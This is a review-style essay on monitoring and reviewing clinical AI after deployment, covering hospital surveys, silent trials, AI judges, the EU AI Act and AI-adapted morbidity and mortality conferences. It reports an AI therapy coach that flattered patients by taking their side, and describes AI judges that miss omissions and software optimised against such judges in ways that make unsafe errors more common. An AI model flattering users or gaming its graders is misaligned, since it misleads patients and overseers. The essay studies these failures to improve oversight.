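*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals, of which 58.1% monitored AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of those did not check continuously for drift, a change in performance over time. The paper also reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after deployment, and describes this as a majority, though it is just under half. If both percentages refer to the same hospitals, about one in twenty monitored AI without evaluating its accuracy. If the sample included hospitals without AI, that share would be higher among hospitals that used it.

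The results were bleaker in a commercial survey, Black Book Research's *New Healthcare AI "Operational Control-Plane" Benchmark Finds Governance Readiness Lagging* (2026), where 75% of respondents reported no routine monitoring of drift or performance. The word "routine" may account for some of the gap between the two surveys, because a hospital that checked its software once after launch could answer yes to the national survey's question and no to Black Book's. The national sample deserves more weight, since Black Book is a market-research firm that announced its results in a press release with an advisory firm, alongside a 90-day plan for fixing the problems.

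The monitoring question does not cover whether organisations record overrides of AI suggestions. In a commercial survey, 84% of respondents said their organisations did not record them consistently. Without that record, analysts cannot compare suggestions that were followed with those that were overridden.

The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses an algorithm that estimates cancer patients' risk of death and prompts oncologists to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes with them. KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money* reports that a routine check found the algorithm had become seven percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study, said that it had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that might have spared a patient unnecessary chemotherapy. Because deaths are easy to count, this decline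 was much easier to notice than a similar one would be in software that recommends treatments.

Such checks need staff and computing power. Robert Califf, then commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in its own clinical care. A Yale study comparing six early-warning systems found large differences between them, but few hospitals could repeat it because a supercomputer had to run the data for several days. Everyday checking also takes time. In the Black Book survey, 59% of frequent users said they spent at least half an hour a day supervising or correcting AI output, and 82% said their employers did not track that time.

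Hospitals cannot rely on manufacturers for evidence that AI devices improve patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial register and the medical literature for every AI device the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated three of them on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. For most of these devices, a hospital's own records may be the first evidence of whether patients benefit.

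### What published deployments describe

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reported on a review of 12 studies of AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system once it was in use.

Yesil does not name the review or say how its studies were found, and his headline overstates its finding. A research team that writes up a project soon after launch may leave out a review process that exists or that the hospital is about to start. Twelve studies are also too few to show that such processes are very rare. If one in ten published deployments described a review process, a random sample of 12 would still include none that did 28% of the time. Penda Health's audit of AI Consult is one example of such a process.

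Research on monitoring methods has the same gap between proposals and practice. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, searched the literature up to November 2023 and included 39 publications. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine reported testing or using the method in clinical practice.

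Andersen and colleagues distinguish between measuring performance directly and watching for signs that it may have changed. Direct methods compare predictions with what happened to patients, so they can only be used once the outcome is known. Indirect methods track the software's input data or the pattern of its output, and can be used immediately. But a change in the data does not always affect accuracy. If a diabetes clinic starts to treat older patients, an indirect method will register the change even if the dosing advice is as good for them as for everyone else.

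The review excluded publications that gave no metric or statistical method, so it would have left out a hospital that examined its AI only by discussing cases in meetings. The nine publications are therefore better evidence about statistical monitoring than about case discussion.

Silent deployment has received more practical testing, though mostly technical. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 75 such trials among 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025. The great majority reported AUC, predictive values and similar measures. "Far fewer" checked the output against the clinical facts at the hospital running the software, and their thoroughness varied. Calculating an AUC requires a record of the right answer, but that record can be a diagnosis code extracted automatically from the file, and the code may be wrong.

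A silent trial can record what clinicians decide without the AI's advice, which gives the hospital a baseline like the one the Taiwanese dialysis group calculated. It cannot measure how clinicians respond to that advice.

NYU Langone Health adds an intermediate stage, according to TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*. It runs a new tool in the background for months, then sends live alerts to a small group of physicians. For an emergency department tool, these are physician leaders, who assess whether the alerts are accurate, timely and relevant. Their reactions are useful, but a junior doctor on a night shift may respond to the same alerts differently.

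### From the log to a decision

What a hospital can review depends on how it uses the AI. Poursoltan and colleagues give examples of what hospitals could record under different arrangements and how they could use the findings. The examples below do not describe particular hospitals.

| Arrangement | What the hospital can record | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A sepsis model runs silently | Predictions, later outcomes, number of alerts staff would have received | Recalibrate the model, change the alert threshold or postpone the launch |
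| A clinician reviews each alert before acting | Risk estimate, clinician's response, time to action, treatment, outcome | Change the alert or the response protocol; expand, restrict or end its use |
| Software starts outreach or triage and staff check afterwards | Actions, cases passed to staff, errors found, time to correction, outcome | Audit more cases or restrict what the software may start |
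| Software carries out a low-risk task automatically | Effects of wrong predictions, safety events, work left for staff | Narrow the task, suspend the software or retire it |

A log is useful only if something prompts a person to review it. Reports of serious harm can do this, but they miss unsound advice that did no harm. A fall in measured accuracy seems a more systematic trigger, but someone has to decide how large a fall matters. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic system whose AUC stayed at about 0.70 over 19 weeks in use, but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 when analysts divided that time into quarters. An alarm set at 0.68 would have gone off in at least one quarter, even though the overall figure was steady. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, lists the choice of metrics that should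 trigger action among the open research questions.

*From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* warns that responsibility for monitoring AI can spread across departments until nobody clearly has it, and that clinicians' complaints may never reach the people who can modify the software. The hospital system it describes assigned monitoring to its existing governance bodies instead of writing a separate protocol. These bodies documented the limits of the AI's use, named the units responsible for supervising it and made adjustments when users reported problems.

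### Clinician review of an AI coach

Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with more than 25,000 mental health clinicians, has published a more detailed account of such a process. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that helps patients practise skills and reflect between therapy sessions. Patients had 352,649 conversations with it over ten months, more than 1,100 a day. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it, and the fifth collaborates with it on research.

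Unlike AI used in a hospital clinic or by a tumour board, the software coach talks to patients directly, so no clinician follows or overrides its advice in each conversation. Reviewers examine what the coach told the patient.

During the conversation, a separate language model checks each patient message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts or violence at home. If the concern is serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources and notifies the patient's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also read their patients' conversations and switch the coach off for one patient or all of them.

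After the conversation, another language model scores it for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Clinical psychologists and social workers then read a selection of conversations. They prioritize those that the safety system flagged and sample low-scoring or unusually long ones more heavily. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations. The clinical team discusses the findings with engineers, and they can rewrite the coach's instructions, adjust the safety thresholds or change how the model scores conversations.

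Scult and colleagues found that the safety system was interrupting patients who described symptoms resembling panic and sending them to crisis resources they did not need. The team adjusted the thresholds and reports that unnecessary interruptions fell, while the system became no worse at detecting real danger.

The other finding, which would have been hard to spot in a single reply, was that when patients complained about a friend or relative, the coach tended to take their side instead of helping them think about their own part in the conflict. The reviewers traced this partly to the coach's memory. Over many messages, it accumulated the patient's version of events and increasingly adopted the patient's emotional tone. The engineers reduced how much earlier conversation the coach could use, and its scores for avoiding flattery improved. Scult and colleagues give no figures for either improvement,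 and they do not discuss whether the shorter memory also meant that the coach lost information that patients wanted it to keep.

Clinicians confirmed poor quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. Flagging therefore helped them use their time well, but the ratio does not show how many poor conversations the software missed. In an invented example, the software flags 50 of every 1,000 conversations, and clinicians would find problems in 40% of those and 10% of the rest. The flagged group would then contain 20 poor conversations and the unflagged group 95. Scult and colleagues do not report what share of conversations the software flagged or how many the clinicians read, so readers cannot do this calculation for the real coach.

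The account also contains little about how patients fared. In 61.9% of conversations, patients used more positive or hopeful language by the end, and in 64.9% they expressed more motivation or readiness to act. An AI model measured both changes within single conversations, without a comparison group. Neither measure shows whether a patient was less depressed a month later. Grow Therapy's programme is good evidence that clinicians can sample past conversations, find faults and get them corrected, but it is not an outcome comparison.

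### When AI models choose and grade the cases

Clinicians at Grow Therapy could not have read 1,100 conversations a day, and hospitals face the same difficulty with AI-written notes. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, a perspective article led from Johns Hopkins University, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) cite one company whose software drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week. Analysts can check a model that predicts death after surgery by looking up whether the patient died. A written note has no single correct version, so somebody has to read it and compare it with the evidence from the visit.

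Developers increasingly use an "AI judge" for this, a model that grades another system's output against written criteria. Clinicians design the criteria and rate a limited number of cases. Developers calibrate the judge on those ratings, and it then grades thousands more cases. It can also select and order the cases that clinicians see.

Abou Mrad and colleagues illustrate the danger with a consultation note written by software. The doctor tells the patient to seek emergency care if her chest pain returns, but the note leaves this out. If the judge's criteria do not cover follow-up instructions, the note can pass. Adding that criterion may not be enough. In a study of eight judge designs, language models were good at noticing added or altered facts, but little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. Detection of omissions partly recovered only when researchers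 had every fact in the transcript checked against the note.

High overall agreement with clinicians can hide these failures. Suppose 5 of 100 notes are unsafe, and a judge passes all five while wrongly rejecting five safe ones. It agrees with clinicians on 90 notes but catches none of the unsafe ones. In an evaluation of software for children's care, judges limited to pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe.

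If clinicians read only the notes that such a judge flags, they will never see the five unsafe ones. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want clinicians to review a random sample of unflagged cases as well, which also gives an estimate of how many problems the judge misses. The sample has to be fairly large to catch a rare omission. If 1% of unflagged notes lack an emergency instruction, clinicians have a 63% chance of seeing at least one such note if they read 100 at random, and a 95% chance if they read 300.

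The clinicians should not know the judge's verdict when they read the note. In a study of mammograms, wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists, and a judge's "pass" could have a similar influence. A panel of several judges does not remove the need for human review. In the evaluation of software for children's care, panels agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge did, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians.

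Clinicians aren't a fully consistent standard either. Three urologists who applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts of 124 consultations reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest handling disagreements differently depending on the question. If clinicians disagree about whether a note includes the emergency instruction, one of them has made a mistake that adjudication can correct. Whether a note is complete enough is partly a matter of opinion, so a report should preserve the range of answers.

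A judge can also change while the system it grades stays the same. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, rewording the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that saw only the second figure might think its software had suddenly deteriorated. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend regularly having the judge regrade a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. If its grades for those cases change, the judge has changed. Clinicians should also check new cases, because the fixed set may no longer resemble the hospital's current patients.

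They also suggest tracking how often clinicians disagree with the judge on a cumulative-sum chart, which surgeons have used to monitor results. In an invented example, clinicians audit 50 cases a month and usually disagree with the judge on about four. The hospital allows for five and keeps a running total of any excess. If the next four months bring 6, 7, 6 and 7 disagreements, the total goes from 1 to 3, 4 and 6. With an alarm set at 6, the hospital would start a review in the fourth month, even though no single month stood out. The alarm would not show whether the judge, the clinical software or the mix of patients had changed.

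Errors that the judge overlooks can become more common if developers also use its scores to improve the software. If they test many prompts for the note-writing system and keep the one with the best score, but the judge cannot detect missing emergency instructions, the chosen version may leave them out more often. In one study, a prompt change reduced dangerous overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to the judge, but it also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. The reduction in overconfidence was only 13.1 points when scored by a judge from a different model family.

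Grow Therapy faces this risk because it uses AI scores to decide which new versions of the coach go on to a trial with patients. Its clinicians' random sample and its comparison of AI scores with human ratings provide some protection. Many projects have less protection. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 health care studies that used AI judges. In 13 of those studies, no human expert helped check the judges, and the others used a median of three experts.

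The case for random sampling is strong because a judge can't refer an error to a clinician if it hasn't recognised the error. The detailed requirements are less certain, and Abou Mrad and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether these requirements are feasible or beneficial. Nineteen of their 66 references are preprints, which have not yet been peer-reviewed.

### What laws and professional bodies ask for

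The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the records that a retrospective review needs. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that the law treats most clinical AI tools as high-risk and places duties on the hospitals that use them as well as the companies that make them. Hospitals must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

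Dennstädt and colleagues expected these duties to take effect in August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Hospitals may need the extra time, since only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU study felt ready.

None of these duties requires a hospital to compare AI advice with patients' later results. A hospital could monitor its system and keep its logs without linking them to outcomes such as blood test results or deaths. To make that link, it has to keep the logs until the outcome is known, which may take several years for cases reviewed by a tumour board.

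US professional guidance is voluntary. On 13 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for agentic AI that performs clinical functions, such as triage or diagnosis. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, its central principle is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The AMA wants health care providers to reassess the evidence and the software's permitted actions frequently. Poor results in a retrospective review could then be a reason to let the software do less. The AMA would also base each party's accountability on its authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

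The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2025) offers a checklist that developers and hospital teams can use to review their own work throughout an AI system's life. It is meant to start discussion between them and help them agree on good practice, so a completed checklist is not independent evidence that a system works.

Rules for AI judges are still at an early stage. Abou Mrad and colleagues note that the FDA's guidance on planned software updates calls for justified reference standards and test data kept separate from development, but sets no accuracy threshold for language models acting as judges. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the agency asks how manufacturers should evaluate a machine that supervises another machine.

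## Case discussion and how a single case is reconstructed

Monitoring can show that an AI system's performance has changed, but rarely why a particular patient was harmed. To find that out, a team has to reconstruct the case. Many hospitals already hold morbidity and mortality (M&M) conferences for this purpose.

### What M&M conferences contribute

Surgeons and anaesthetists began to discuss complicated cases regularly in the early twentieth century, according to *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (de Vos, Verhagen and Hamming, 2023). At a typical meeting, a doctor describes a patient's case in chronological order, colleagues look for what went wrong, and the group may agree on a change, such as a new checklist. Hospitals also use the meetings to teach junior doctors.

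François, Prate and colleagues (2016), in *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences*, studied 59 conferences at three French university hospitals and followed their decisions for a year. The conferences produced 282 plans for improvement, and departments at least partly carried out 76% of them. Only 35 plans (12%) were evaluated with an audit or another formal measure of whether the change had worked, and 47% had no named person in charge.

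Departments scored higher on the researchers' index of effectiveness if they presented cases in a standard format and recorded their decisions. The index adds up points for each plan the researchers found by reading documents and observing a meeting. The link with recording is therefore partly built into the index, because a department that wrote more down gave them more to count.

It is less clear whether patients benefit. François and colleagues cite a few single-hospital studies in which pneumonia or cardiac arrests became less common, and others that found no improvement. De Vos and colleagues point out that complication rates depend on many things besides the conference, so researchers cannot isolate its effect.

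Many researchers have therefore surveyed the participants. *Assessment of the contribution of morbidity and mortality conferences* surveyed 698 people who attended 54 French conferences. Of these, 91% were satisfied with how their conference was run, and they saw better and safer care as its main benefits. *Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation* (Steel, Janda and colleagues, 2024) included 16 studies, 13 of which used surveys. It excluded studies of clinical outcomes, so it cannot show whether patients do better. *Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference* (Dermody, Thorne and Morrison, 2025) tested a standard template by rating presentations before and after its introduction.

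*Perioperative Team-Based Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Samost-Williams, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) reviews seven studies of conferences where several specialties or professions review surgical care together. None of the studies had a control group. One hospital completed 15 of 23 planned improvements. At another, the heart-surgery rating rose from one star to three, but the conferences were part of a larger improvement project.

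The review also reports how conclusions changed at one hospital after its meetings adopted a structured format. Most participants judged a complication avoidable in 23% of cases before the change and in 54% afterwards, and the share of complications they traced to care before the operation rose from 7% to 26%. Samost-Williams and colleagues interpret this as better recognition of avoidable harm. However, the format may only have made participants more willing to call a complication avoidable, and there was no independent count to check their judgements against.

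All of this evidence comes from ordinary clinical review. When a case involves AI, the team also needs to know what the software received and displayed, and the patient's chart may not contain either.

### The AI M&M framework

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting the morbidity and mortality conference to AI. The adapted conference would cover errors and near-misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) involving AI that staff use, even if the AI's contribution is plausible but uncertain. It would not cover patients' own use of consumer chatbots. Mui and colleagues think the ordinary format needs adapting because vendors update AI systems and often control the records, and because the same output can be safe in one workflow and dangerous in another.

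Their procedure has five steps:

1. Someone detects an error, near-miss or unsafe practice, for example through a clinician's report, a chart review or an audit.
2. The clinician fills in a standard intake form.
3. The hospital preserves the evidence: the prompt or other input, the output, the user's role, the clinical context, the software version, what the screen showed, and any logs.
4. A group with clinical, informatics, safety and other expertise reconstructs and classifies the event.
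5. The group assigns a corrective action, with an owner, a deadline and a plan for follow-up.

Clinicians do not have to carry out a technical investigation. They supply what they know, and an investigator adds the rest where possible.

| Who supplies it | Fields |
|---|---|
| Clinician | Case title; how the event was reported; setting; AI tool; user's role; clinical context; prompt or other input; AI output; expected safe output; observed failure; actual or potential harm; supporting literature |
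| Investigator | Owner of the tool; approved use; actual use; deployment status; version and configuration; origin and completeness of the data; availability of logs; whether monitoring should have caught the event; who can make the correction; whether the event exposes a weakness in governance |

The "expected safe output" need not be a different treatment. It can be a question, a warning or a refusal to advise.

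The forms have two gaps. Mui and colleagues say that intake should record the action taken, but the clinician's form has no line for it. They also want hospitals to preserve what the screen showed, but neither form has a separate line for that. A hospital that adopts the forms should add both lines. Otherwise, reviewers may not be able to tell whether the clinician followed the advice or could see a warning.

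If technical details are missing, the group classifies what it can and records the gap, which may itself need correcting. AI can help code large numbers of cases, but people make the final classification and assign the corrective action.

The classification has four parts. The trigger is the condition that exposed the weakness, and the mechanism is the process that produced the risk. The clinical pathway is the effect on care, and the corrective action is what the group decides to change. In one of Mui and colleagues' examples, the trigger is a bystander's reassurance, and the mechanism is that the AI gives this reassurance too much weight. The effect on care is that the AI treats the patient's case as less urgent than it is. The corrective action is to test the AI against attempts to play down symptoms and to add safeguards that escalate such cases.

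Mui and colleagues want the review group to be independent of the AI's developers and free of relationships with vendors. It also needs the authority to assign corrections and a clear rule for when to inform hospital leaders, vendors or regulators.

### Tool-in-loop attribution

In what Mui and colleagues call tool-in-loop attribution, reviewers follow a case from the patient's circumstances and the input data to the AI's output, the screen, the clinician's interpretation, the action and its effect on the patient. They then examine how the hospital detected the problem and responded. At each point, they look for a new risk or for an earlier error that nobody stopped. Mui and colleagues reject the choice between blaming an event entirely on the AI and blaming it entirely on the clinician.

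The correction depends on where in the process the risk arose. If the model gave bad advice despite good data, the vendor may need to retrain it or revise its prompt. If clinicians could not see where a figure came from, the hospital may need to link the output to its source. The hospital can also train staff, add a verification step or restrict the tool's use. Mui and colleagues want reviews to avoid blame but still make someone responsible for each correction.

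Reviewers also have to ask whether the AI contributed to the harm. Drug-safety investigators treat a report of harm as a suspicion, because another drug may explain the harm better. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* applies this reasoning to AI, where an error can come from poor data, a scanner, other software or the operator's skills. A hospital that doesn't look for the source may switch off a system it could have corrected.

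### The test on five vignettes

Mui and colleagues tried the classification on five illustrative outpatient cases. They generated the cases with language models, using the same instruction each time to act as a decision-support assistant for clinicians. They list Claude Opus 4.7 as the tool in four cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the other.

In the first case, the AI recommends refilling daily methotrexate, an arthritis drug, and misses that confusing daily with weekly doses can be fatal. In another, it chooses an antibiotic that strengthens the effect of the blood thinner warfarin. It recommends "standard dosing" of amoxicillin for a child without calculating a dose from his weight. It renews an oestrogen-containing contraceptive for a woman who has had an unexplained blood clot. It also advises no extra steroid during surgery for a woman whose years on prednisone may have suppressed her own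 steroid production.

Two clinicians classified each case on all four parts and agreed on all 20 classifications. Their initials, SB and PM, match those of Sanjay Basu and Paulius Mui, two of the paper's four authors. Mui conceived the framework, and both worked on its methodology.

Two people who developed a classification together are likely to understand its categories in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that other people would agree. The published classifications are also descriptive phrases rather than choices from a fixed list, and Mui and colleagues give no rule for deciding when two descriptions match.

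The test also left out most of the work a real case requires. Each form already contained the prompt, the output, the error and a safe answer, so the reviewers had nothing to reconstruct. The vignettes ended with the AI's advice. No doctor read a screen or made a decision, and no patient took the drug, so the reviewers could not test most of tool-in-loop attribution. No one carried out the corrective actions to see whether they prevented the error from happening again.

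The number of cases is also small. If each case counts as one observation, agreement on all five is statistically compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 48%. Even agreement on all of 20 independent classifications would be compatible with a rate as low as 83%. Clinicians can disagree widely about AI errors, as the ten annotators in Chen and colleagues' pilot did when they judged whether decisions were potentially harmful.

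Mui and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs testing across reviewers, institutions and tools. A more demanding test would be to give the same real files to reviewers at several hospitals, remove the logs from some of the files, and compare the findings.

### Two reconstructions of real events

A preserved prompt can show reviewers what a clinical AI was not told. In one published case, surgeons were treating a 69-year-old man with a broken hip, blood clots in both legs and a large bleed in his thigh. They had to decide whether to place a filter in the main vein from his legs to stop clots from reaching his lungs. They asked ChatGPT four general questions, including one about the risk to patients already taking blood thinners, and concluded that he didn't need a filter. The questions did not mention that he was receiving only a low, preventive dose of blood thinners.

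The surgeons had copied the questions and answers into his record, and the internal medicine consultants pointed out the mistake. Like ChatGPT, the consultants did not recommend a filter at that point, but for different reasons. The patient later tolerated a full dose of blood thinner without complications. The case would therefore count as a match in a concordance study and as a success in an outcome comparison. When the physicians who published the case asked ChatGPT again and specified the preventive dose, its answer put more emphasis on the continuing risk and the patient's individual circumstances.

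In Mui and colleagues' terms, the risk came from the input. They would also treat the use of an unapproved consumer tool as a governance problem. The hospital had no formal AI policy at the time.

Input can also be wrong when it comes from another system instead of a person. *Unintended adverse consequences of a clinical decision support system* (Stone, 2017) describes two cases in which the problem was related to external systems that fed data into the decision-support software. Reviewers who examined only the software's rules could miss such a fault.

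### An insulin dose and an old kidney test

In this invented case, a man of 72 with type 2 diabetes injects 30 units of long-acting insulin every evening. On 14 May his morning glucose readings are high. A dosing tool built on a language model suggests 36 units, and his doctor accepts. The last kidney test in the clinic's file, from September, shows an eGFR of 62. The eGFR estimates how well the kidneys filter blood, and lower is worse. On 23 May the man's wife cannot wake him. The ambulance crew measures his glucose at 1.9 mmol/L (34 mg/dL), which is dangerously low. He recovers, but the hospital finds that his eGFR is 28.

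A diabetes nurse reads the ambulance report and fills in the intake form. Under "expected safe output", she writes that the tool should have asked for a new kidney test before suggesting more insulin. A pharmacist then learns that a heart clinic at another hospital measured an eGFR of 33 on 6 May, but the diabetes clinic never received the result. The earlier result matters because the emergency test alone could not show that the patient's kidneys were already weak at the 14 May visit. If they had failed after the visit, a new test that day might have looked normal.

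Suppose the team has only the doctor's note: "Morning glucose high. Insulin 30 to 36 units per dosing tool. Review in 3 months." The team can work out that the patient's kidney function had fallen and that the doctor raised the dose. It cannot tell whether the tool used the old result, had no result, or doesn't take kidney function into account. The screen might have displayed a warning. The doctor doesn't remember one, but he is recalling one of many visits and now knows the patient's outcome.

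If the hospital saved the prompt, the team can see that it contained "eGFR 62" with no date. The team then reruns the prompt in the same version of the tool with 33 in place of 62, and the tool suggests reducing the dose to 24 units. The tool adjusts for kidney function, so the old result explains its original advice. If it had suggested 36 units again, a newer test would not have improved the advice, and the vendor would need to change how the tool handles reduced kidney function. The team runs each prompt several times because the tool's answers may vary.

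The version record shows that the date of the kidney test was missing because the vendor's 2 May update had removed it. The previous version included the date and withheld any increase if the result was more than six months old. Without this record, the team might rerun the case on a later release in which the vendor had already fixed the fault, and wrongly conclude that the tool had worked properly.

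The saved screen shows the new dose in large type above an "accept" button. The doctor would have had to open a second screen to see the data behind the suggestion, and even there the kidney result had no date. The finding would have been different if red text above the dose had shown that the kidney test was eight months old. The team would then have asked why the doctor went ahead, and might have discovered that the same warning appears at most visits and that doctors have stopped reading it.

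| | With the clinical note only | With the prompt, version and screen |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Kidney function had fallen since the last test on file | The same |
| Mechanism | Unknown: the fault could lie in the data, the tool, the screen or the doctor's response | An update removed the test date, so the tool used an eight-month-old result as if it were current, and the doctor could not see its age |
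| Clinical pathway | The doctor accepted a higher dose, and severe hypoglycaemia followed nine days later | The same |
| Corrective action | Test kidney function before large increases; start saving the tool's prompts and output | Restore the date and the six-month check; show the date beside the dose; obtain kidney results from the other hospital; check other patients treated since 2 May |

Even the complete record does not prove that the extra six units caused the emergency. With such weak kidneys, the man might have had severe low blood sugar even on his old dose. The team can be more confident that the suggestion was unsound than that it caused the harm.

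The review ends with assigned work. The pharmacist contacts the vendor that week, and the clinic manager checks in September whether doctors have accepted any more increases based on old kidney tests.

### A good result after a poor suggestion

On 20 May a woman of 67 who lives alone visits the same clinic. Her kidney function has also declined since the last test on file. The tool suggests raising her insulin from 28 to 34 units, and her doctor accepts. Three days after a dose increase, a nurse phones every patient who lives alone. The woman reports a night-time reading of 4.0 mmol/L (72 mg/dL), just above the low range, and the doctor returns her to 28 units. By August her HbA1c has fallen from 8.2% to 7.6%.

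The tool's suggestion for her was as unsound as its suggestion for the man, and for the same reason, but an outcome comparison that recorded only the accepted suggestion and the August blood test would count her as a success for the tool. The nurse's call may have prevented a similar emergency. The man did not get a call because he lived with his wife. One possible correction is to phone everyone whose dose goes up, which the clinic can see by comparing the two files but not from his file alone.

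Her case fits Mui and colleagues' definition of a near-miss, but someone has to recognise it as one, and the nurse recorded an ordinary dose change. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals are more likely to identify such events when clinicians realise that AI was involved. Staff also underreport incidents, partly because of a culture of blame, according to *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well*. Even the near-misses that staff notice seldom reach a conference. In François and colleagues' study, only 9 of 766 case presentations were about near-misses, and the rest were about deaths or complications.

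If the woman had skipped her insulin that week, the dose might have done no harm and nobody would have had a reason to change it. A conference limited to harms and near-misses would be very unlikely to discuss her case.

Doctors also cannot learn from such a conference how common the fault is or how many sound decisions a correction would delay. Suppose doctors at the clinic have accepted 400 dose increases since the update, 60 of them based on kidney tests more than six months old. The clinic retests those 60 patients and finds that kidney function has fallen sharply in six, including the man and the woman, while the old result is still about right in the other 54. Requiring a new test before every such increase would have stopped six unsafe increases and delayed 54 sound ones. The clinic may well decide that stopping the six is worth a few days' delay for the others, but it could not have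 made that comparison from the man's case alone.

*Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors* examined the mistakes of an AI tool that screens colon biopsies. The tool missed abnormalities in 7.9% of cases, but most of its misses did not harm the patient. Often, biopsies from other parts of the colon showed the same abnormality, or the missed finding was a low-risk polyp that needed no treatment after its removal. Knowing why these misses were harmless could help a hospital avoid rejecting a usable tool because of its error rate, or overlooking how much patients' safety depended on the other biopsies.

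The Scottish Academy's practice guide says that M&M reviews can also share good practice and need not follow an adverse event. De Vos and colleagues describe a weekly meeting at their hospital in Leiden where surgical teams review every patient discharged the previous week, including those who did well, and then look ahead to the next week's patients. They think this helps staff see how often care goes well and why, though they report no measured effect on patients. A surgical team may discharge few enough patients to review them all, but a busy diabetes clinic would have to draw a random sample, as Penda's quality team did for its audit of 100 cases.

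## Studies of how people assign credit and blame to AI

After a team reconstructs a case, it still has to decide who or what deserves credit or blame. In most experiments on this question, lay people judged invented cases. Clinicians took part in one of the experiments below, and in surveys, interviews and fieldwork. None of these studies observed a review meeting where a team judged an AI-assisted decision after learning the patient's outcome.

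### Cause, responsibility and blame

Someone can contribute to a mistake without deserving blame for it. In the invented case of the 72-year-old man, the vendor's update and the doctor who accepted the suggestion both contributed to the higher insulin dose. Responsibility depends on what each party's duties were. The vendor should have tested its update, and the clinic should have checked what the update changed. Blaming someone means judging that they failed in a duty they could reasonably have met. The doctor could not see that the kidney test was eight months old, so a team might decide he deserves little blame.

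Credit can be divided similarly. The nurse who phoned the 67-year-old woman may have prevented an emergency, but she phoned because the clinic had a rule about patients who live alone, so whoever wrote the rule deserves some of the credit.

*Diffused responsibility*, an article about AI that supports clinical decisions, separates causal, moral and legal responsibility. It argues that a hospital with a "digital tumor board" would need a place where patients and clinicians could establish the cause of harm, settle liability and forgive mistakes. It suggests sharing blame and liability among the parties according to the risk in each case.

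The experiments measure different parts of how people assign credit and blame. Mock jurors decide on liability, which is close to blame. Researchers may tell them to treat the cause of the harm as settled, but a review team has to work out the cause itself.

### Mock jurors and a chemotherapy dose

Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law might discourage doctors from using AI, because a doctor who follows unusual advice departs from standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether potential jurors judge doctors this way. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose. In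 every version, the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new US participants, German adults and 248 physicians from four German academic hospitals. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

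| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose given | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

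(The article prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

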